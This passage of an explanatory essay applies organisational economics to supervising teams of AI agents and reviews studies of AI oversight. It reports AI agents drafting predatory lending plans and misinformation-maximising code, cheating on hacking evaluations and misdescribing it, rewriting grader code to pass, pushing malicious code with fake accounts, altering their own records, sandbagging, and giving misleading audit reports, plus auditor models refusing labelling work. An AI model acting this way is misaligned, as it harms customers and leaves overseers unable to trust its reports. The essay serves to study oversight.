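A cap on the number of agents is also easy to get around. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lets its operator neglect it for longer. If agents at half speed could work alone for 54 minutes instead of 27, one person could handle 19 of them, but together they would do slightly less work than ten at full speed. Conversely, a company that may run only ten agents can run faster ones, and their supervisor will fall further behind. A limit would have to apply to the amount of work that needs competent review, however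 many agents produce it.

Supporters of a limit can reply that a competent person doesn't have to read everything. In another of the biology laboratory's tests, an agent had to tell when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right legs, which alternate when a fly walks, so he could quickly see whether the analysis had gone badly wrong. The graph wouldn't reveal a smaller error that attached every label to the wrong video frame. Still, quick checks like this let one expert oversee more agents, and the payments company could look for similar checks in each of its ten fields.

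The company could also let its agents write without limit in a test environment and restrict only what reached customers. The agents would finish 600 changes a day, and ten experts could read 300 of them. After a five-day week, 1,500 changes would be waiting for review, unless at least half of each day's changes were safe to release unread and someone could identify them.

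## Whether coordinators or specialists should have the last word

Even with an expert in every field, the payments company would have to settle disagreements among the experts, such as the one over 30-day keys and 90-day backups. Suppose the lead proposes a third plan, moving the backups to an outside service that manages its own keys, and both specialists would have to drop theirs. The lead is responsible for how the parts fit together, but the encryption specialist knows far more about keys than she does. Whose plan should the company follow?

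Garicano's model leaves that question open. Hart and Moore (2005), in *On the Design of Hierarchies*, start from the conflict itself.

### A chain of command for each decision

An "asset" in Hart and Moore's model stands for a decision, such as how to run the encryption system. Each asset has a chain of command, which ranks the people who have a say over it. A specialist tries to think of ideas about one asset, and a coordinator tries to think of ideas about using several assets together. Either may come up with nothing. Only one idea can go ahead on each asset. The most senior person decides if she has an idea, and otherwise she defers to the next person down.

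A coordinator's idea has value only if she controls every asset it needs, so a single specialist who outranks her can block it by having an idea of his own. In an example from Hart and Moore's *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999), an earlier version of the paper, a coordinator wants to offer an airplane's passengers a discount at a hotel, but the hotel specialist wants to spend the next three months refurbishing it.

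Hart and Moore conclude that coordinators should usually outrank specialists. They assume that the more assets a person has to think about, the less often she has an idea. A coordinator who rarely has ideas is worth employing only if those ideas are very valuable, and they have no value if specialists keep blocking them. They compare this to serving in tennis, where a player tries the fast, risky serve first and keeps the slow, safe one in reserve. Similarly, if a senior coordinator doesn't come up with an idea, the specialists can still use theirs.

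Blocking gets worse as the number of assets grows. Suppose a coordinator's plan needs all ten of the payments company's teams, and each team's specialist has an idea half the time. If the specialists outrank her, only one in 1,024 of her plans goes ahead. If she outranks them, each of her plans displaces five specialists' ideas on average, so it has to be worth more than those five ideas combined.

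### A worked case

A smaller example shows how the two rankings compare. The numbers are an illustration, but the formulas are Hart and Moore's. There are two assets, with one specialist for each and one coordinator for both. Let *c* be the chance that the coordinator has an idea and *C* its value, and let *s* be the chance that a specialist has an idea and *S* its value. The expected values are

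coordinator on top = cC + (1 − c) × 2sS

specialists on top = 2sS + (1 − s)² × cC

The first formula lets the specialists decide only when the coordinator has no idea, while the second lets her decide only when neither specialist has one.

Suppose the coordinator has an idea worth 3 with probability 0.2, and each of two specialists has an idea worth 1 with probability 0.5. The expected value is 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.40 if the coordinator has the last word, and 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.15 if the specialists do.

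The ranking matters only when the coordinator and at least one specialist have ideas, which happens 15 percent of the time. In those cases, the specialists' ideas are worth 4/3 on average, because sometimes both specialists have one. The coordinator should therefore rank above the specialists if her idea is worth more than 4/3, and here it is worth 3. If specialists had ideas more often, both would have one in more of these conflicts, so the threshold would be higher, but it would always stay between the value of one specialist's idea and the value of two.

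### When the coordinator can be wrong

Ideas in Hart and Moore's model never do harm, and this assumption doesn't suit a lead with limited expertise. Suppose instead that the coordinator's idea is right with probability *r*. It gains 3 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, and she can't tell in advance which it will be. On average, her idea is worth

3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2

This equals 4/3 when r is 2/3. If she is right less often than that, the specialists should be on top.

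| How often the coordinator is right | Coordinator on top | Specialists on top |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 67% | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Between 40 percent and 67 percent, her ideas are still useful when the specialists have none of their own. Below 40 percent, they do more harm than good, so the company would do better to ignore them.

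The threshold of two-thirds depends on the numbers in the example. If a wrong idea exposed every customer's data, the loss would be far more than 2 and the lead would have to be right far more often. Whatever the numbers, a coordinator's breadth of view justifies putting her in charge only if she is right often enough when she overrules people who know more. The lead might be right nine times out of ten about databases but no more than half the time about encryption, so her overall record would be a poor guide to whether she should settle a dispute over encryption keys.

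The specialists' ideas can also be worth less when they conflict. In the example, two specialists' ideas are worth twice as much as one, even though the plans for keys and backups partly defeat each other. If the two ideas were worth nothing whenever both went ahead, the coordinator would need to be right only 53 percent of the time to deserve the top position. A company whose teams often have conflicting plans can therefore accept a less reliable coordinator.

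Hart and Moore also suggest giving a weak coordinator a different job. They assume that everyone can do every task equally well. If the lead in the example became a second database specialist, the expected value would be 1.25. To beat that as a senior coordinator, she would have to be right more than 85 percent of the time. On this assumption, if coordinators have ideas less often than specialists, a company should never rank a coordinator below the specialists. It should put her above them if her ideas are good enough, and otherwise give her a different job.

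People at the payments company can't swap jobs so easily. The lead could move to databases, but nobody there could replace the cryptographer. When tasks are fixed, Hart and Moore have no general rule for ranking three or more people, and it can make sense to rank a coordinator below specialists. They suggest that in an alliance between two firms, the person who looks for joint opportunities may rank below the head of each firm because the firms' separate work matters more.

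### Why the result may not be a pyramid

In a pyramid, each person has the same boss on every asset they work on. Hart and Moore show that this is best if any two tasks worth doing either have no assets in common or one includes all the assets of the other. They admit that this further condition is strong.

The payments company probably doesn't meet this condition. One coordinator might look after the keys that the encryption and database teams share, while another looks after the customer records that the database and fraud teams share. Both coordinators need the database team, but neither's task includes the other's. In a four-asset example of this kind, Hart and Moore find that the best arrangement gives one person two bosses, as in matrix management. So even if coordinators should outrank specialists, it doesn't follow that every dispute should go up a single line to the lead.

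### Deciding and vetoing

Rank wouldn't matter much if everyone wanted the same result and knew what each idea was worth, because whoever was in charge would choose the best one. Hart and Moore therefore give reasons why people might not be able to do that. One is lack of time, as when army officers send conflicting orders in the middle of a battle without knowing what the others have planned. Limited expertise has a similar effect, because the lead may have all afternoon to read three plans for the backups and still not know which is best.

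The model also leaves out the power to veto bad plans, which most supervisors have. In the 1999 version, a senior person with no idea of her own never wants to veto a junior's idea, because she neither gains nor loses from it. But a supervisor's job is often to stop things. The lead can veto a plan for handling the company's keys if she recognises that it is bad, even though she would need a better plan than the specialists' to decide the matter herself.

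Another example shows how much this can lower the standard a supervisor must meet. Suppose specialists take 1,000 actions, of which 950 gain 1 each and 50 lose 10 each, for a total of 450. A supervisor who stops half the bad actions and a tenth of the good ones prevents 250 in losses and gives up 95 in gains, which raises the total to 605. She misses half the bad actions, and nearly four of every five actions she stops are good, but she is still worth having because each bad action loses ten times what a good one gains. She does need some knowledge, since stopping a tenth of all actions at random would reduce the total from 450 to 405.

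A wrong veto also tends to do less harm than a wrong decision, because the specialist can usually explain the plan and try again. There are exceptions, such as vetoing an urgent repair to a flaw that criminals are already using. A veto alone is also not enough, because if the lead rejects both specialists' plans, the company still needs to do something with its keys and backups.

### What teams of agents leave out

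A company may need a coordinator even if every specialist is trustworthy. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think so in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In a study led by Anthropic, they gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents that used the same model. They designed each task so that the best solution for business conflicted with ethical behaviour.

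Ten of the tasks were for an imaginary consultancy, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 percent and mentions that its most profitable customers often include poorer people and minorities who refinance their loans or pay late fees. The agents on a team played managers, specialists and interns, and worked by email until a "communication director" wrote the proposal. The researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing its own proposal.

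The other two tasks were for a software team. A project manager divided the work among coding agents, and each coder needed another coder's approval for each finished piece. One task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

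AI graders scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric based on the constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. For the software, the researchers ran the finished programs and measured views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics in all three settings:

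| Setting | Team's business score compared with a single agent's | Team's ethics score compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 |

The bank's request produced one of the largest differences between the single agent and the team. Shen and colleagues report in their summary of the study that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and steering them towards repeated refinancing, and it added a plan for defending this to regulators.

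Single agents refused more often than the consultancy teams, and a refusal gets a high ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores. On the graders' original scale from 1 to 7, the teams scored 2.92 points lower than single agents with refusals included and 2.27 points lower without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also gave the single agents higher ethics scores, 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an ethicist, but they were told to judge what a proposal would do and ignore how carefully it was worded.

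Shen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how the teams divided the work. An agent assigned to search the web or project the bank's income focused almost entirely on that task and tended to drop any constraint the manager hadn't written into it. A single agent had to consider the whole problem, so it was more likely to identify who would be hurt.

In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote code that ranked the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88 percent were false, compared with 20 percent for a single agent's program. Each file might have looked fine to someone who read only that file.

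These teams had managers. When the researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with three to 16 agents in various arrangements, hierarchies did slightly worse than other structures on both business and ethics. Putting an agent above the specialists evidently isn't enough if its job is to get the proposal finished. Some agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agents who raised concerns had no power to make anyone address them, which is an argument for giving a coordinator authority that the specialists can't work around, though the study didn't test whether that would have helped.

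The size of the problem also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, falling to 0.05 and 0.01, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Teams using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were no less ethical than single agents by the same rubric, mainly because the single agents scored badly too. The results therefore show that a company can't assume a team will behave as well as its members, though they don't show that every team will behave worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly concludes from real cases that a group may lack safety properties that each of its members has.

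### Where central coordination helped and hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared four ways of organising a team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator divides the task, checks the workers' results and combines them, and the workers don't talk to each other. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate until they reach consensus. An *independent* team combines its members' answers without a coordinator or debate. A *hybrid* team has a coordinator but also lets the workers exchange messages.

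Central coordination nearly doubled the success rate on one set of tasks and halved it on another:

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
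| Planning in a Minecraft game | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

A simple average of the six gives 45.5 percent for single agents and 44.0 percent for centralised teams, so a coordinator helps only with some kinds of work. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's filings and a third could study its operations, and the coordinator could then combine their findings. Making an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order, so only one agent had anything useful to do. The coordinator still divided the steps among three agents, and the team used its limited budget on messages.

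Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on web research and office work, where they beat single agents by 9.2 and 5.6 percent respectively. They also did less badly on the planning game. This is some evidence for letting specialists settle matters among themselves, although the agents in these debates were not experts in different fields.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to gain little or nothing when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Newer models have since overtaken the most capable ones they tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a single agent may now exceed that rate on more of these tasks. The software and command-line results are rough because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each kind with each arrangement.

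The coordinator's advantage is clearer in the errors. These are the shares that Kim and colleagues report for four kinds of error:

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numerical errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
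| Misunderstandings between agents | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The centralised team was the least likely to leave out information it needed, whereas teams with managers in the consultancy study lost track of important constraints. In the financial tasks, an agent needed the missing information to get the right answer, so the coordinator had good reason to look for it, while in the consultancy, leaving out the constraint made the proposal more profitable. A coordinator may be much better at keeping track of information that helps the team finish its task than at preserving constraints that get in the way.

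Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors are easy to mistake for failure rates, but they estimate how much extra work arose when coordination between agents failed. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

How much a coordinator reduces failures depends on how many errors she can recognise. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this by assuming that errors are independent and that one uncaught error makes the job fail. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each in a different field, and each has a 2 percent chance of making an error. Without a coordinator, the job fails 18.3 percent of the time. A coordinator who catches three-quarters of all errors reduces this to 4.9 percent. But if she catches three-quarters of the errors in her own field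 and none in the other nine, the job still fails 17.0 percent of the time. The lead at the payments company would be in this second position.

### Coordinators without a separate test

Neither study shows how good a company's supervisors need to be. Kim and colleagues' coordinators divided the work, checked it and wrote up the result, so when a centralised team did well, the cause could have been a sensible division of the task rather than good checking. The results also don't show how often a coordinator overruled a worker who was right, which is what the lead would most need to know before overruling the cryptographer.

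The closest test was an experiment on web research that combined strong and weak models. For all three companies' models, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, it also beat a team in which every agent was strong, scoring 0.42 to 0.32. That last result was not typical, though it is encouraging for a lead who knows less than her agents. Across a wider set of mixed teams, centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. The tasks also had definite answers, so a coordinator could do well by passing on what its workers found. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a coordinator could stop its workers from doing something harmful.

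In both studies, the higher-ranking agents were also AI models with fairly general knowledge, and none had expertise as uneven as the lead's. No agent in the consultancy or the software teams had the separate job of enforcing ethical limits, with the power to stop the work. Shen and colleagues suggest future research on organisation-wide rules and monitoring agents.

The payments company could start by testing its lead on past disputes whose right answers are now known, with the outcomes removed. Comparing her decisions with the specialists' would give an estimate of r for each field. But a small test wouldn't settle who should have the last word. If she were right in 20 of 30 encryption disputes, her true rate could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. In the worked case, that range includes some rates that favor the lead and others that favor the specialists.

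### Dividing the authority

The company doesn't have to give either side the last word on everything. Hart and Moore's ranking leaves many decisions to specialists, since a senior coordinator with few ideas rarely overrules anyone. In the worked example, specialists are free to decide 80 percent of the time. When the gains from coordination are moderate, Hart and Moore often find that the best firm has coordinators at the top and specialists below. When the gains are very large, it has coordinators at every level, and when they are small, the firm should split up.

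Hart and Moore also describe an arrangement in which two people each outrank the other on different matters. It works well if most of their ideas concern one asset at a time, but if both need every asset for their plans, they will block each other. They note that the head of one division often needs another's approval for an idea that encroaches on that division's territory. At the payments company, the encryption specialist could choose the encryption method without asking anyone, but would need the database specialist's agreement to change how long keys last. Neither decision would require the lead to understand cryptography.

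Dividing work clearly between agents can prevent conflicts but may also prevent cooperation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, describes Claude models writing code together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced conflicting changes that nobody merged. The later Opus 4.8 and Mythos models mostly avoided this by keeping to their own files. The same approach would stop the encryption and database agents from overwriting each other's work, but each would still write its own schedule, one for keys and the other for backups.

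Combining a coordinator with direct contact between specialists doesn't reliably solve this. Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams did a little better than centralised ones on software engineering and the planning game, but their overall success rate was slightly lower (45.2 percent against 46.3 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The hybrid teams used about six times as much text as a single agent, while centralised teams used about four times as much. Misunderstandings between agents rose to 12.4 percent. If specialists can also settle matters among themselves, the company needs to specify which agreements the coordinator can reopen.

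A coordinator could also have the power only to stop work or send it back. Shen and colleagues' software teams come closest to showing how this might go wrong. Each piece of code needed approval from another coder, who could reject it with comments. The approvers tended to run the existing tests and then approve the code. In one case, an agent that had written a fairly balanced way of ranking articles approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation, without pointing out that the two conflicted. The approvers also had their own code to finish, so a coordinator with no other job might do better, but she would need something definite to look for. A test that counted false stories among the 50 recommendations would have exposed the fault to somebody who couldn't read the ranking code.

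For the backups, the lead could send both schedules back until the specialists can restore an old backup. They would probably find a solution themselves, such as keeping the keys for 90 days under tighter security. If they couldn't agree, she could order the company to stop destroying keys in the meantime. A thief who got in during the delay could steal more keys, but the company can destroy a key later and can't recover one it has already destroyed.

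## Whether a supervisor can rely on reports from below

The lead can stop the company from destroying its keys only if she knows that the two schedules conflict, but she never sees the schedules. She sees ten reports, each an AI supervisor's summary of the work of ten agents. The encryption supervisor may truthfully report that key management is finished and passes its tests, but this gives her no reason to ask how long the keys last.

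### What disappears between levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that losses of this kind limit how large a firm can grow. He defined *control* as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If that share is *a* between each level and the next, the share that survives across a firm with *n* levels is

a^(n − 1)

The loss affects both instructions going down and information coming up. The payments company has three levels, so its reports go through two handoffs. If each handoff preserves 90 percent of what matters, 81 percent reaches the lead. Another layer of supervisors would add a third handoff, and 73 percent would reach her.

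A larger company would still do more work towards the lead's aims. With a span of ten, 100 agents do 81 agents' worth of such work, and 1,000 agents with one more level do 729. But the work that doesn't serve her aims grows from 19 agents' worth to 271. In Williamson's model, that work mainly wastes wages, but it could do much more harm when agents can move customers' money.

Williamson took the idea partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories or pictures along a line. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his description of one in which eighteen people redrew an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and ended up with a recognisable cat. People who retold stories could badly distort them and still believe they had left out only unimportant details.

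AI agents can forward a file without changing a character, so they can avoid some of this. But the lead can't read 600 changes a day in full, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. Williamson noted that a fully occupied executive can learn about a new part of the firm only by giving up detail about the rest.

Smaller spans would let each supervisor read more carefully, but they require more levels. With a span of five, 100 agents need four levels instead of three. Each of the three handoffs would have to preserve more than 93.2 percent of what matters to do better than two handoffs that each preserve 90 percent.

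van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn add changes over time to the model. They conclude from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the person in charge has too little information left to work out what is wrong. That it must happen everywhere depends on their assumptions. Still, a lead in that position would have trouble noticing it, because the missing information is what would have alerted her.

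### Loss, bias and deliberate misreporting

Williamson's losses occur even when everyone has the same goal. If details go missing at random, the lead can recover many of them by asking again or looking at more of the work. With *bias*, the same kinds of fact go missing each time, so asking again may leave the same gap. With *deliberate misreporting*, an agent hides information it has, and it may change what it hides when the lead changes her checks.

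The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, running each model 475 times. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models broke the rules in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, and the true rates may be higher because the automated monitor could have missed cases. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged what they had done but presented it as permitted.

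Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. If so, telling agents to be honest may not help much, because an agent that considers a shortcut acceptable can leave it out of an honest report. A supervisor would probably learn more by asking which systems an agent contacted than by asking whether it broke any rules.

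Training can make this bias worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an encryption agent makes 100 mistakes, and its reviewer can recognise 50 of them. Training on her corrections removes 45 of those 50 and none of the others. She used to catch half of the agent's mistakes and now catches one in 11. She would record 90 percent fewer mistakes, although the agent makes only 45 percent fewer.

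A summary can also omit the worst part of a record. In another AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using several fake accounts to persuade its maintainer. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that one passage of the model's reasoning was apparently so deceptive that the AI summarising it refused to continue. The refusal described the problem well and would have been a useful warning to anyone who read it, but a system that treated refusals as missing data would have discarded it.

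### Investigators who depended on AI analysts

Wijk and colleagues themselves had to rely on reports from below when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. They had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

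Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often managing large trees of helper agents. OpenAI provided the computing credits for free, worth about $400,000 in total, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to follow, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings.

The investigators read selected excerpts, spot-checked the analysis and traced random messages back to their source. They also used 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved to test their method for reconstructing when each action took place. But an excerpt was hard to interpret without a lot of context, so they often had to take the agents' word for what had happened. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts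 that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues expect they missed other errors.

The investigators also found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's report didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst look at the case, it said the first report might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators didn't see either analyst lie outright, but they considered the first report substantially misleading.

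The analysts could also have been dishonest. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using a model to report partly on copies of itself. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying. Some of those agents had also altered small parts of their own records.

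Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Nobody had that much time, and they say the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. The findings they could compare with a separate record deserve more trust than anecdotes about what agents were thinking, which they often couldn't check.

### A test of AI auditors

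To measure how often an AI auditor is right, researchers need transcripts for which they already know the answer. METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. The two kinds of misconduct that get most of the attention are *reward hacking*, which is getting a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, and *sandbagging*, which is deliberately performing below one's ability.

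*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that an auditor wrongly flagged one in 20 well-behaved transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging.

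In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that solves programming problems. It found that it shared some code with the program that would grade it, and changed that code so that every answer would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that this would give it a perfect score.

Hall and Thompson also tried two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. Different instructions might have worked, but the researchers wanted to stay close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that upgrades its auditor could have the same problem, so it should check that the new model will perform the task.

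The 80 percent figure for sandbagging may be too optimistic. METR found no severe natural cases, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then had another model remove any mention of these instructions from the reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary models.

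METR's auditors also needed to see an agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well. Seeing the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. An agent that holds back may leave only a mediocre answer. AISI also found that some models wrote down very little reasoning for the steps where they cheated.

### What a flag is worth

An auditor that catches 80 percent of misconduct and raises false alarms on 5 percent of good work sounds fairly accurate, but most of its flags can still be wrong. Suppose it reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 1 percent contain misconduct. It catches 80 of the 100 bad ones and also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Of its 575 flags, only 14 percent are right. This share depends heavily on how common misconduct is:

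| Transcripts with misconduct | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |

The auditor is still useful. With misconduct at 1 percent, 575 transcripts picked at random would contain about six bad ones, while the 575 the auditor flags contain 80. People could read the flagged transcripts in 96 hours at ten minutes each, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. But the lead can judge only the ones about databases, so she would need experts in the other nine fields to separate the real cases from the false alarms.

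Nobody would look at the 20 missed cases. The company could make the auditor more sensitive, but Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch more of the real problems also produced more false alarms. They concluded that the auditors they tested weren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case. If one of the 20 was an agent leaking customers' card numbers, catching the other 80 wouldn't make up for it.

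They were much more positive about using auditors to estimate how common misconduct is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to know which flags are right, as long as the auditor's error rates are known:

misconduct rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75 percent of the transcripts, so the formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1 percent. The company could repeat the calculation every month to see whether its agents were getting better or worse.

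This works best when misconduct is fairly common. If the false-alarm rate is really 4.5 or 5.5 percent, the estimate of 1 percent changes to 1.7 or 0.3 percent. With misconduct at 10 percent, within the range AISI found for cheating, the same error changes the estimate only to 10.6 or 9.4 percent. The company also can't assume that error rates from METR's collection hold for its own agents, so it needs experts to check some flagged and some unflagged transcripts from its own work.

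### Starting from the agent's explanation

Human reviewers can also adopt an agent's viewpoint. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people judged an AI's answers in fields they mostly didn't know, including contract law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

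In one study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to an AI. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time. Half of them had read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no significant difference overall, but this half was more often right when the AI was wrong.

The other study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received the AI's list of points to check. Those with the list got 73 percent of the questions right, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Research tended to make people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group paid $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that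 confirming any one of the AI's claims also made people more confident in its conclusion.

The participants showed some judgment, since they moved further towards the AI's answer when it was right. A separate group of only ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answer and got 73 percent right. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study, though two others did very badly. The AI models were old and the tasks were simple, so the exact figures may not apply to software review. But the participants were in much the same position as the lead when she reads about encryption, and even after 20 minutes of research per question they were no more accurate than the system they were checking.

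In software development, an agent usually submits an explanation with its code. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI argue that even a good reviewer tends to accept the intention stated in that explanation. They also describe a slower effect. Agents write more and more of a company's code, tests and documentation, which reviewers use to decide what looks normal. If agents consistently overlook the same kind of fault, the tests will gradually come to miss it too. The analysis doesn't measure how often either effect misleads reviewers.

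### Ways to check the reports

The lead can skip some levels by having people read a random sample of raw records. This can uncover faults and also show where information gets lost. Suppose an expert finds 50 problems in the encryption agents' records. The agents mentioned 45 of them to their supervisor, and the supervisor mentioned 27 of those to the lead. The agents passed on 90 percent of the problems and the supervisor passed on only 60 percent of what the agents reported, so the company should try to improve the supervisor's reporting first.

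It may help if agents can't tell which records somebody will read. The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that a firm's layers of management don't limit its size if employees never know when their bosses are watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, saying it holds only under bold extra assumptions. Even if Calvo and Wellisz were right about effort, surprise checks wouldn't restore a detail that an honest supervisor left out because it seemed unimportant. Such checks also require a reader who understands the work and has time to learn the context, which Wijk and colleagues often lacked.

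Planting known faults tests the whole chain without requiring the lead to understand them. A cryptographer could plant 20 faults in a test copy of the system, and the company could count how many appear in the lead's report. If 18 do, then between 70 and 97 percent of faults of that kind probably reach the report. But planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, as METR's sandbagging examples probably were. A dishonest agent that recognised a planted fault could report it and stay silent about the real ones. The method is therefore better at measuring loss and bias than at detecting deliberate misreporting.

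Reviewers who know the field could also examine the work before they read the agent's explanation. A cryptographer, for example, could write down how often the number has to change, check the code, and then read the encryption agent's summary. Any difference between the code and the summary would be a reason to look further.

It would do less for the lead. Without an explanation she would be close to guessing, as the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study were before they saw the AI's answers. She might gain more from asking for the strongest argument against approving the routine as well as the argument for it. In that study, seeing both sides helped people mainly when the AI was wrong, which is when she most needs help.

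## Whether more layers catch more failures

A lead who doubts one supervisor's report could have a second supervisor check the same work. How much that helps depends partly on what the company does when the two disagree. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this question in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). People who judge projects mistakenly reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, it goes ahead if any one of several people approves it.

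### Approval in series and in parallel

Suppose each checker at the payments company approves 90 percent of good changes and 20 percent of bad ones, and the checkers make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90% | 20% |
| Two checkers, both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Two checkers, either may approve | 99% | 36% |
| Three checkers, all must approve | 72.9% | 0.8% |
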